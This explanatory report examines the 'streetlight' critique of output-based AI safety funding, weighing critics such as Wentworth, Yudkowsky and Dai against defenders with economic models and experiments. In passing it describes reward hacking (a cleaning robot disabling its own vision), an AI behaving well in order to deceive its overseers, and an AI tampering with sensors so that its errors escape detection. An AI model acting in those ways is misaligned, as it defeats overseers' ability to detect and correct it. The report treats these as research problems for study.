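# The streetlight critique of output-based AI safety funding, and the defenses against it

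## What was funded, and what the critics say went wrong

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the missing thing is likely to be. It is named after an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight. The drunk admits that he lost them in the park, but says he is looking there because that is where the light is. In *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) traced the story as far back as the Boston Herald of May 24, 1924. In that version, a man who lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue is looking for it in Copley Square.

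Forty years later, in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to scientific method, complaining that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the work in the behavioral sciences. Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* gives an example from medicine. Doctors used to give heart-attack patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat, and they judged the drugs by that effect because it was quick to measure. In the early 1990s cardiologists realized that the drugs were killing about 56,000 patients a year. The linguist Noam Chomsky, however, has used the same joke simply to describe how science works, since researchers have no choice but to look where the light is.

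Critics apply the streetlight joke to funders of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. They say early funders wanted visible, publishable results, and so drew money and people toward easy problems and away from the ones that matter most. They object to output-based funding, which means choosing or renewing grants based on results an outsider can see, such as papers, software or events.

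### The funders

The funding at issue began with a conference on the future of AI that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small nonprofit in Boston, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for a research program. Most of the money was to go to technical work on AI, according to CSER (2015), a research center at Cambridge that Musk advised. FLI ran an open competition and awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

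Part of that came from a second funder, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had made risks from AI a priority in March 2015 and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. It added $1,186,000 to FLI's competition so that the review panel could fund every proposal it had judged to be among the strongest. Open Philanthropy's staff also wanted the first formal competition in the subject to go well, so that academics would think it worth entering. This is field-building, or spending meant to increase the number, skill and standing of people in a research field. The staff wrote that it was too early to be confident about which lines of research would turn out to matter, and they were glad to see a wide range of topics. The winners' subjects included autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI, and machines that learn what people want by watching them.

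### Accident problems

The easy problems, in the critics' telling, are mostly of one kind, and a single paper set out the standard list. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents in machine learning systems, that is, in programs that learn from data or from trial and error. By accidents they meant unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. The authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The first of them, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy read the first round of applications to FLI. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and they illustrated each of their five with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

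- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way across the room.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object it picks up.
- Safe exploration: it should try out different ways of mopping, without ever trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
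- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in offices, and somebody puts it to work on a factory floor.

These problems are grouped by where the design fails. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong goal. With scalable oversight, people could judge whether the robot did well, but doing so often enough to train it would be too expensive. In the remaining cases, the goal is right, but the robot does damage while it is still learning or because its training did not resemble the place where it is used.

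The vase example shows what research on an accident problem looks like. A designer could subtract points for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might damage. The designer could instead penalize change in general. The simplest way is to penalize the robot according to how much the room differs from its starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would resist every change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This also fails in some cases, because a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. Another proposal would replace doing nothing with a routine already known to be safe, and have the robot improve on it.

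None of these is a finished solution, and the paper doesn't present any of them as one. But each suggests the next, and a researcher can test any of them on a robot in a simulated room. Work of this kind is legible, meaning that people outside it can easily understand and assess it. In this report, "accident problems" means all unintended harmful behaviors that researchers can study through such experiments on existing systems.

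### Hard problems

The critics' "hard problems" are the obstacles to aligning AI (getting it to pursue what its makers intend) when it is much more capable than the people overseeing it. A simulated room is less useful for studying these problems because such systems did not exist in 2015, and one of them might behave well precisely because someone was watching. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently aware system can choose its visible behavior to deceive, so inspecting that behavior cannot show whether the system is aligned.

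Much of the work on such problems is conceptual research, which tries to state a problem correctly or find the right concepts for it, with few experiments to check the results. The best-known program is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should reason and decide, which most outsiders cannot follow. It was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000.

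*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts from the observation that the usual theory of rational choice treats an agent like a person playing a video game, who sits outside the game, presses buttons and sees what happens. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and if it understands that world well enough, it can predict its own behavior. Such predictions cause trouble even in a trivial choice known as the five-and-ten problem.

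A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to maximize its money. It has access to its own source code and to the rule that it receives whichever bill it takes. It decides by searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

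One would expect the program to take the $10, but it could take the $5 if there is a proof of the following statement, S: "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0. This makes S true. The first half holds because the program took the $5 and got $5. The second half holds because the program does not take the $10, and in logic an if-statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it.

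So a proof of S would make S true, and the program can work this out for itself. Here a result in mathematical logic comes in. Löb's theorem, from 1955, covers any statement S for which one can prove that a proof of S would imply the truth of S. For every such statement, the theorem guarantees that one can prove S itself. Writing □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

□(□S → S) → □S

So a proof of S exists. The program finds it and takes the $5, on the grounds that the $10 would have been worth nothing.

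More search time does not fix the mistake, because it appears only when the program has enough time to search. Replacing proofs with probabilities in the obvious way does not help either. The expected value of an action depends on the probability of each outcome given that action, and if the agent is certain not to take the action, calculating that probability means dividing zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-dollar example to show that standard theory has no sound account of "what would happen if I did otherwise" for an agent that can predict itself. They see the same lack of understanding in other questions, such as how an agent could trust a successor much more intelligent than itself. Researchers on this problem have no test they can run to show whether a proposed concept is the right one, and their output, if any, is a better way of asking the question.

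FLI did fund some conceptual research. One of its 37 grants went to Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, who had written about the five-and-ten problem in 2013, and another to Ramana Kumar, for software to study agents that reason about modified versions of themselves. Fallenstein's summary compared the work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the equation for a rocket's motion in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket to reach space. The critics' case is therefore about proportions and what happened over time, since funders did not shut conceptual research out altogether.

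### The charge, in three claims

In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth opened *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem of the whole field, with the streetlight joke. Wentworth (2024) argues that researchers with tangible results keep going and keep their funding, whether or not the results bear on anything important. Yudkowsky had already claimed that almost everyone in the field is there to work on problems "on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper". Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, adds that problems which company leaders and policymakers find hard to understand are likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and so go neglected.

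These are complaints about somewhat different things, and it helps to take the charge apart. As a charge against the funders it needs three claims, each of which can be true or false separately:

- (a) Funders required visible output.
- (b) This moved money and people toward easier problems.
- (c) The neglected problems mattered more, and researchers could have worked on them.

Claim (a) is documented. FLI, for instance, told applicants in its call for proposals that strong proposals would state what they aimed to produce and when, though this doesn't establish that the panel chose proposals on that basis.

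Claim (b) is causal, but a field can drift toward easy problems without any push from its funders. Wentworth describes several ways this one might have: newcomers flinch from problems they don't know how to start on, student clubs recruit undergraduates who lack the technical background for the hard parts, and company heads prefer whichever theory of safety lets them keep building. If influences like these were the main cause, the field may well be concentrated on easy problems, but not because funders demanded output.

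Even if (a) and (b) both hold, they don't show that the funders made a mistake. Wentworth concedes in passing that, under the selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones to work on. The charge therefore also needs (c), that the neglected problems are more important and were attackable, meaning that a competent researcher had some reasonable way to begin. The critics disagree about whether the problems were attackable. Wentworth thinks that some people, especially physicists, see ways to start on the hard problems, while Yudkowsky writes that these problems "are in fact out of reach".

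Dai makes a stronger version of the first half. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a problem they can understand remains open. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so work on highly legible problems may have negative value. This assumes that leaders hold back when they see an unsolved problem, which some of Dai's readers doubted.

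Defenders of the funders have four replies. They answer (a) by arguing that funders could not reliably judge conceptual work, so visible output was the only standard they could apply with any confidence. The main evidence is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. A reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* who sympathized with the critics also granted that it is hard to decide whom to fund if good work stays illegible for years.

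In response to (b), defenders say that fundable projects trained researchers, and so brought people into the field who would otherwise never have worked on the hard problems.

The other two replies address (c). The first is that fundable work built a credible field. This gave the work value beyond its results, which bears on whether the neglected problems mattered more. Google's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), the company's announcement of the five accident problems, made the case for credibility at the time. It described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and argued for grounding it in real machine learning research. The second reply is that nobody could yet attack the hard problems, which directly denies the second half of (c). A reviewer of Wentworth's essay wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting "is actually correct prioritization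 by tractability".

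## How renewing only productive researchers shifts a field toward easy problems

Claim (b) holds only if a demand for visible output changes what people work on. This could happen through choice, if researchers pick easier problems because they expect funders to judge them by results. It could also happen through survival, if researchers choose freely but those who pick hard problems run out of money. Yudkowsky argues mainly from choice and Wentworth mainly from survival.

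### What researchers choose

In *AGI Ruin* (2022, revised May 2025), Yudkowsky asks why anyone who can publish a paper, claim success and get funded would take on a harder, more unpleasant project that will probably fail. This incentive would do less harm if funders could tell real progress from apparent progress and paid only for the real kind, but Yudkowsky thinks they can't. He writes that the field has no "recognition function" for real progress, and that a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise.

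Yudkowsky gives his reasons for thinking so earlier in the essay. Engineers usually learn which designs are good by watching bad ones fail. He expects many of the problems of very capable AI to stay hidden in weaker systems, where people could still recover from a failure. One such problem is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. He reasons that if this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the others will appear only after it. A technique that works on today's systems has not been tested against those later problems.

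Yudkowsky names no researchers who switched problems for the sake of a paper, so his argument rests on what one would expect researchers to do. It also supports the funders' defense that visible output was the only workable standard, because if nobody could recognize progress on the hard problems, a funder who paid for such work could not have known whether the money was achieving anything. In the 2022 version, Yudkowsky wrote that funders could not tell good work from bad unless he stood over their shoulders and evaluated everything.

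### Who is still there a year later

The selection model in Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* works even if nobody is cynical. In its example, two new graduates, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of support. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when cameras and other sensors show something different. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

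After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she isn't making progress and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's opinion, Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether humanity survives, but that is very hard to measure, while his small results are easy to see.

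The funder plays little part in this story, because Alice leaves by choice. Wentworth adds that she might instead have burned out, or that funders might have "correctly" seen that she had no outputs and stopped paying her. A renewal decision removes her only in that last version, and even then the funder is right that she had no outputs. Alice has also learned why the obvious approaches to the problem don't work, which is useful, but a funder who counts results gives her no credit for it.

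One commenter on the essay disputed the example, arguing that the theoretical objections to debate concern worst cases and do not show that a patched-together version would fail. On that view, Bob could be making real progress, and Alice may have given up at the first difficulty.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose a funder supports 100 researchers, 50 on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, a researcher has a 5% chance of getting a result worth showing on the hard problem and a 60% chance on the easy one. (These rates are illustrative.) Every year the funder renews those who have a result and drops everyone else.

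After one year, an average of 2.5 people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one. The hard problem's share of the field has fallen from 50% to about 8%. After two years it is under 1%. Each review multiplies the ratio of hard-problem to easy-problem researchers by 5/60, so after n yearly reviews

hard : easy = (1/12)ⁿ : 1

Nobody in the example has changed their mind about what matters, and the funder has never expressed a preference for the easy problem.

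Less frequent reviews weaken the effect. Suppose the funder waits three years and then renews anyone who has had at least one result. A researcher on the hard problem has a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of renewal, and one on the easy problem has a 1 − 0.40³, or about 94%, chance. About 7 researchers remain on the hard problem and 47 on the easy one.

| When the funder reviews | Left on hard problem | Left on easy problem | Hard share |
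|---|---|---|---|
| After year 1 | 2.5 | 30 | 8% |
| After years 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 18 | 0.7% |
| After years 1, 2 and 3 | 0.006 | 10.8 | 0.06% |
| Once, after 3 years | 7.1 | 46.8 | 13% |
| Once, after 10 years | 20 | 50 | 29% |

Real funders are rarely this strict. Suppose ours reviews everyone yearly but also renews half of the people who have no results to show. The yearly chance of renewal is then 52.5% on the hard problem and 80% on the easy one. The share of researchers on the hard problem falls to 40% after one year and 11% after five, so leniency slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

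The shift stops if the funder fills every vacancy and sends half of the newcomers to each problem. The hard problem's share of researchers then settles at about 30%, but nearly half of the people working on it are in their first year, compared with one in five on the easy problem. This would be a serious handicap if Wentworth is right that people need years of technical study before they can see how to approach the hard problems.

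The calculation doesn't include the value of either problem, so the shares would be the same whether the hard problem decided the future of humanity or was a waste of time. This is why Wentworth has to concede that the easy problems might be the right ones.

A critic has to put a value on the results to show that the shift is a loss. In the example, a year of work on the easy problem produces 12 times as many showable results as a year on the hard one. If nothing else counts, the shift is a loss only when one hard result is worth more than 12 easy ones. Wentworth would say it is, because he thinks Bob's results are worth nothing for the problems that matter. Someone who thinks today's results will carry over to more capable systems could reasonably disagree. Better records of who got renewed would not settle this disagreement, which is about claim (c).

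Some researchers who commented on Wentworth's essay described a milder version of the example in real funding. One admitted to having churned out papers for longer than was sensible, and blamed short grants, which require visible progress, for the delay in changing habits. Another, who was defending the training program MATS, still wanted some of its graduates to have a year or two to explore without the pressure of six-month grants. These are a few people's accounts of recent years, and they are little evidence about the grants of 2015 to 2017.

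### Turning away from the problem

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers drift toward easy problems before any funder has reviewed them. His example is Carol, who also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases, nobody could then detect a problem, so nobody could find and fix mistakes or train the system to behave better. She briefly wonders whether one could do without accurate sensor feedback altogether.

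At this point, Wentworth says, Carol is thinking about the core of the problem for the first time. Within seconds she finds that she has no idea where to start, so she flinches and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that she only means to help with near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems itself. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

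If this is the main cause, changing grant terms would achieve little. A funder could promise Carol ten years of support and she would still turn away in the first few seconds. Wentworth therefore proposes recruiting different people, with roughly the technical background of a physics postdoc.

The evidence for flinching is thin. Wentworth admits to speculating about what goes on in other researchers' heads, and apologizes to them for it. One commenter asked whether flinching really happens, since in their experience people in the field win approval for pointing out new difficulties. Another answered "Yes, absolutely", and recalled that five years earlier people had said more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related to safety. But those people were describing a conscious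 decision, made partly for money, which fits Yudkowsky's account of choice at least as well as it fits a reflex.

### The same drift without safety funders

Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer who now works on agent foundations, argues in *What just happened* (2026) that academic research drifts in the same way. He blames "publish or perish", which makes researchers develop ideas in paper-sized pieces and defend each piece separately. He points out that Newton and Darwin developed their ideas in books and letters.

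One of Ngo's examples comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Until recently, almost all of the theory dealt with programs that keep a separate table entry for every situation they might meet. Most interesting tasks involve far too many situations for a table, but assuming one makes theorems easier to prove.

Another example is the theory of how programs generalize from data. Ngo says that for decades theorists concentrated on models with few adjustable parameters relative to the amount of data. Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and generalize well anyway. As early as 1995, a statistician commenting on a leading machine learning conference asked why such networks did not just memorize their data. Ngo thinks an important reason theorists neglected these networks was that theorems about the smaller models were easier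 to prove, but does not claim to be sure.

Rif A. Saurous, who was a graduate student in the field at MIT from 1997 to 2002, read a draft and corrected part of this account. The theorists did use models with as many parameters as data points, and they had theories about them. They dismissed neural networks partly because they had tried to reproduce Yann LeCun's results and could not get the networks to train. So they used methods that were easier to train and easier to prove things about, and treated each advantage as an argument for the other. It took about ten years and much faster hardware for them to see how wrong they were.

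The correction makes this a better test of the critics' argument because it separates two causes that are easy to confuse. As Ngo says, these researchers stayed with what they could prove. They had also tried the alternative and failed, which is a respectable reason to work on something else, even if doing so turned out to be a mistake. No AI safety funder was involved. When such funders later supported academics, those academics' careers already depended on publishing regularly, so some drift toward publishable problems was likely whatever the grant terms were.

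### Could legible work do harm?

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai argues that work on easy problems can not only waste time and money but also leave the world worse off, because it brings deployment closer, just as work that makes AI more powerful does.

Suppose company leaders will deploy a very capable system as soon as every problem they understand looks solved. Those problems will take eight years to solve, and the ones they don't understand will take ten, so the leaders will deploy two years too early. If extra researchers solve the first group in five years instead, the leaders will deploy five years too early, and the extra work will have made things worse.

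Now suppose competition forces the leaders to deploy after six years, even if some problems are still unsolved. The extra researchers then do some good, because the legible problems are solved by that time and otherwise would not be. The illegible problems are unsolved either way.

Several of Dai's readers thought the second case more realistic. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected companies to deploy a system even if somebody clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

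Dai replied that one can restate the argument for whichever problems do hold up a release, such as stopping a model from helping terrorists build biological weapons. The logic then works, but the claim is much narrower. A critic who wants to use it against the funders of 2015 to 2017 would have to show that companies would otherwise have delayed a release until they solved the problems those funders paid for.

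Another objection holds even if leaders do wait. Dai attributes it to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. The objection is that researchers may need to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, to gain the knowledge and skills for a less legible one, such as aligning much more capable models. Dai doubts that the less legible problem depends so heavily on the legible one, and asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

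Wentworth accepts Dai's conclusion more readily than the reasoning. He wrote in a comment that he is suspicious of arguments of the form "this improvement is bad because people will respond to it badly." He worries instead that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and his main example is the same training from human feedback.

In the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo describes another route to harm. He writes that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the last decade, and so helped the three leading companies toward human-level AI in the name of safety. If so, they brought powerful AI closer even if no leader was waiting for a safety problem to be solved. A commenter replied that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that it is unclear whether any other course open to the field would have produced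 a better balance between the two.

Dai's argument also implies that if leaders do hold back when they understand a problem, explaining an illegible problem to them is almost as good as solving it. Some researchers on current systems believe they are already explaining such problems, or that the problems will become clear without their help. They expect that as AI improves, its failures will become obvious to executives and governments, who will then need solutions that somebody has already worked out.

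### Replies to Wentworth

Two later reviewers scored Wentworth's essay −4 and +4. The one who gave it −4 complained that it mostly takes its central premise for granted, which Wentworth acknowledges at the start. He writes that arguing against every researcher's reasons for working on an easier problem would take hundreds of pages, so he links to older essays and asks readers to have that argument there. The reviewer did not think those essays filled the gap. Wentworth's essay therefore explains how a field could come to neglect its important problems, for readers who already believe that AI safety has done so.

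This reviewer called much of the supposed streetlighting correct prioritization. In the worked example, that means either that a hard result is worth less than 12 easy ones or that the hard problem's 5% should be closer to zero.

The reviewer also took up a comment Leo Gao made when the essay came out. Gao wrote that most work in most fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. Gao estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a big machine learning conference contribute nothing toward general AI, and noted that AI has still advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth agreed about the 90% but answered that in alignment, the poor work is also the work that spreads and attracts followers.

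Gao replied that this had long been true of AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed the company's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably such models improve with size. The example shows that a field can reward the wrong things and still succeed. But the researchers worked at a company willing to pay for their work, so they did not depend on academics' approval. In the worked example, the 2.5 people left on the hard problem have no such employer, and the next review removes nearly all of them.

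The friendlier reviewer found the account of streetlighting and flinching insightful, but objected more fundamentally that Wentworth writes as if alignment were a single large problem that everyone ought to face directly. The reviewer thought that people with good research taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, and that it would be healthier to see the field as an attempt to understand something deeply.

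Another commenter thought that sticking with doomed approaches for too long had probably done as much damage as streetlighting, and pointed to research programs from 2018 that have made little progress since. Theorists also disagree about what the hard problems are. The lists that Wentworth links to all differ, and Christiano has published 27 points of disagreement with Yudkowsky's list.

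## What paying for measured output does to research effort

Apart from selection, researchers may change subject because they can see which work gets funded, as Yudkowsky argues. Economists have a standard model of this choice, although they usually illustrate it with teachers, factory workers and builders.

### Two tasks, one of them measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both sides could be right, because a bonus affects how much people work and what they work on.

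In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. An hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so any bonus for the measured task makes it the better use of every hour, and the other task gets nothing. They also assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus. Without this assumption, a worker on a fixed wage would do no work.

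Under these assumptions, they prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to measure. A builder rushing to earn the bonus would take less care in ways the homeowner can't check.

If Wentworth is right that results like Bob's are worth nothing for the problems that matter, a funder should never pay for them. But a funder may reasonably think that measured work has some value of its own, and then whether to pay for it depends on how much value it has.

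### When a bonus pays off

Suppose a researcher can do measured work, such as papers on accident problems, or unmeasured work, such as conceptual research. A unit of effort on measured work is worth 1 to the funder, and a unit on unmeasured work is worth 3. The researcher values a unit of either kind at m, which stands for curiosity or concern about the problem. The funder can also pay a bonus of b for each unit of measured work. The burden of effort on the researcher equals half the square of total effort, so each additional unit is more tiring than the last.

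Without a bonus, the researcher works until the burden of one more unit of effort equals its value, which happens at a total effort of m. They have no preference between the kinds of work, so they do the kind the funder prefers, and the funder gets 3m.

With a bonus of 1, a unit of measured work brings the researcher m + 1, while a unit of unmeasured work still brings m. All the effort goes to measured work, the total rises to m + 1, and the funder gets m + 1. The bonus is better for the funder if

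m + 1 > 3m, that is, if m < 0.5

| Researcher's own motivation (m) | Value to funder, no bonus | Value to funder, bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |

When m is 1, the bonus doubles the researcher's effort but cuts the value of the work by a third. When m is 0.1, the bonus nearly quadruples the value. So the critics are right about people who would have worked hard on AI safety anyway, as MIRI's researchers presumably would have, and the funders are right about people who would otherwise have done very little, presumably including an academic with no previous interest in the subject.

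The table leaves out the cost of the bonus. The funder pays out m + 1, the full value of the work, and can recover only part of it by reducing the fixed part of the grant. The extra unit of effort is a burden of m + ½ to the researcher and brings only m in satisfaction, so the researcher needs at least ½ in compensation. After this ½ is subtracted, the bonus is worth paying only if m is below 0.25.

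The result also depends on the value of 3 for unmeasured work. For a value of v, the bonus is better in the table's terms when m is below 1/(v − 1). That threshold is about 0.09 for v = 12 and 2 for v = 1.5. If unmeasured work is worth no more than measured work, the bonus is always better. So the answer again depends on claim (c).

A funder who could tell which researchers are less motivated would do better by giving bonuses only to them than by giving bonuses to everybody or nobody. Suppose half of the researchers have an m of 0.1 and half have an m of 1. The average value per researcher is 1.65 if nobody gets a bonus, 1.55 if everybody does, and 2.05 if only the less motivated half do.

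Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend something similar even for workers who are all alike. They would give one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the tasks that are hard to measure. The person paid a bonus then has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. A research funder would have trouble identifying people with a high m, because anyone who would like a fixed salary and no deadlines has a reason to claim one.

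### Displacement and outside rewards

The example assumes that every hour spent on papers is an hour lost to unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat the general case. If we ignore the researcher's dislike of risky pay, and the researcher does some of each kind of work, their formula for the best bonus becomes

b = 1 − 3d

where d is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. If d is 1, the best bonus is −2, meaning that the funder would like to discourage measured work. The best bonus is zero if d is one third. If measured work makes the other kind easier, d is negative and the funder should pay a bonus of more than 1.

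Christiano's objection to Dai, that aligning current models may teach researchers how to align more capable ones, implies that d is negative. Critics who think that easy problems only use up researchers' time are assuming that d is close to 1. Nobody has measured d for AI safety, and it probably varies a lot between projects.

A fixed grant also works only if nobody else rewards measured work, and universities do. In the example, even a small outside reward would lead the researcher to put all their effort into measured work, and a funder who offered no bonus would get a little over m instead of 3m. This is how the academic drift that Ngo describes appears in the model.

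As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should restrict competing activities, such as outside work, most when the main job is hard to measure. They see this as one reason bureaucracies have so many rules. For conceptual research, the nearest equivalent would be to employ people outside universities, somewhere that doesn't count their papers.

### Why failure looks like idleness

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) offers an explanation for why scientists, who largely run their own institutions, keep paying for results despite the harm this can do. In its model, researchers choose how hard to work and how risky a project to take on. A risky project is more likely to produce nothing publishable, but is worth more if it succeeds. The people who decide on jobs and prizes see only the publications, so when a project produces none, they cannot tell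 whether the researcher was unlucky or lazy.

If funders could see effort, they could give everyone who worked as agreed the same reward, with or without results. Researchers would then have no reason to avoid risk and would take as much of it as was best for science, even if nobody else could see how risky their projects were. But when effort is hidden, equal rewards would let researchers do nothing and still be rewarded. Funders therefore have to reward publications more than failures, which makes risky projects less attractive.

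Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with a numerical example. Let e be effort and r be risk, both between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and the average value of such a result is r, so the expected output is

e × r × (1 − r)

Output is greatest at full effort and a risk of one half, where it equals 0.25. If researchers choose the reward system that suits them best, output is only about 0.203, or 19% lower. A planner who cared mainly about output could reach 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries much more than minor ones, but researchers would be worse off because they would be more likely to have little to show for their work.

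Gross and Bergstrom prove that researchers take too little risk when effort affects only the chance of publication. For the more realistic case in which effort also improves the results, they give a second numerical example but no general proof. They also assume that all researchers are alike and that each does a single project. Real researchers can combine safe and risky projects, and can often salvage something useful from a failure.

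The model supports a better defense of funders than critics usually acknowledge. Gross and Bergstrom note that many funders run programs for risky research but still ask applicants what their last grant produced. They call this a mixed message, but think it may be a reasonable compromise when outputs are all anyone can verify. To an outsider, Wentworth's Alice, who spent months learning why her problem is hard, looks much like someone who did nothing. In a small field, though, a funder might know Alice well enough to tell the difference, and in the model this ability is enough to remove the bias against risk.

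The planner's solution would be of little use for conceptual research because it depends on recognizing a major discovery when someone makes one. In the model, everyone can see what a finished result is worth. Yudkowsky denies that this is true of AI safety.

A survey gives some support to the idea that people avoid risk to protect their livelihoods. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked American academics how hypothetical grants would change their research. Longer grants made only those with tenure more willing to take risks.

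### An experiment with mountains and gems

In the cases described so far, rewards for visible results caused the drift toward easy work. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that early news of something fairly good can be enough to cause the same drift, even when people earn the full value of what they find.

In an illustrative example, there are five players and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of 6 and a 20% chance of 15. The players choose projects one after another, see how all the chosen projects turned out, and then choose again. Several players can pick the same project without reducing its value.

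If they know nothing at the start, they spread out and try all five projects. Each earns 3.6 on average in the first round. In the second round everyone takes the best project found, which is worth 11.0 on average, for a total of 14.6.

Now suppose they learn at the start that one particular project is worth 6. A player who tries something else gives up 2.4 on average in the first round, in return for a 20% chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the second round, an expected gain of 1.8. So all five take the known project twice and earn 12 each, and they never find a project worth 15, which they would otherwise have found 67% of the time. Each player is acting sensibly, but ignores how much the other four would also profit from a discovery.

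Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this online in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly students. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, the least valuable gem, and 20% chances of hiding a ruby or a diamond. In some of the 720 rounds, players saw at the start what one mountain contained, and in others they saw nothing.

Showing participants a ruby reduced the share of unknown mountains they explored by 39 percentage points and their earnings by about 5%. In rounds with a diamond, seeing the ruby made them 56% less likely to find the diamond. Showing them a topaz had no significant effect.

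Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to reach a mountain could profit from it, seeing a ruby still reduced exploration, by about 20 points, but no longer lowered earnings. When only the first player could profit, seeing a ruby made no significant difference.

This game supports the critics' view that a field can crowd around a moderately good option, like the ruby. It doesn't support their view that funders are to blame, because it has no funder and nobody in it is paid for publishing. The closest equivalent of the ruby in AI safety may have been the list of five accident problems, where researchers could expect to make some progress.

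The players also knew that one mountain in five hid a diamond. AI safety researchers don't know the equivalent figure for the hard problems, and the result depends on it. If the chance of a project worth 15 in the earlier example falls from 20% to 10%, and the chance of a worthless project rises by the same amount, players who know nothing earn 9.8 on average. Players who know about the project worth 6 still earn 12, so searching under the streetlight is now the better policy. Someone who thinks that nobody could have solved the hard problems in 2015 would say that the funders were in this situation.

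### Forty years of gene research

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease, using a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They sorted the links into weak, middling and strong. By 2000, some diseases had a middling link as their best lead, and others had only weak ones. One might expect later research to go better for the diseases with a middling link.

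It did worse. The researchers report the difference in the chance of finding a strong gene as 16 percentage points in their introduction and 11 points in their detailed results. They report the average delay as 2.8 years in the introduction and 1.7 years in the detailed results.

A 1982 study found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. Researchers concentrated on that gene and identified the real cause, a different gene, only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, the early leads were all weak. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

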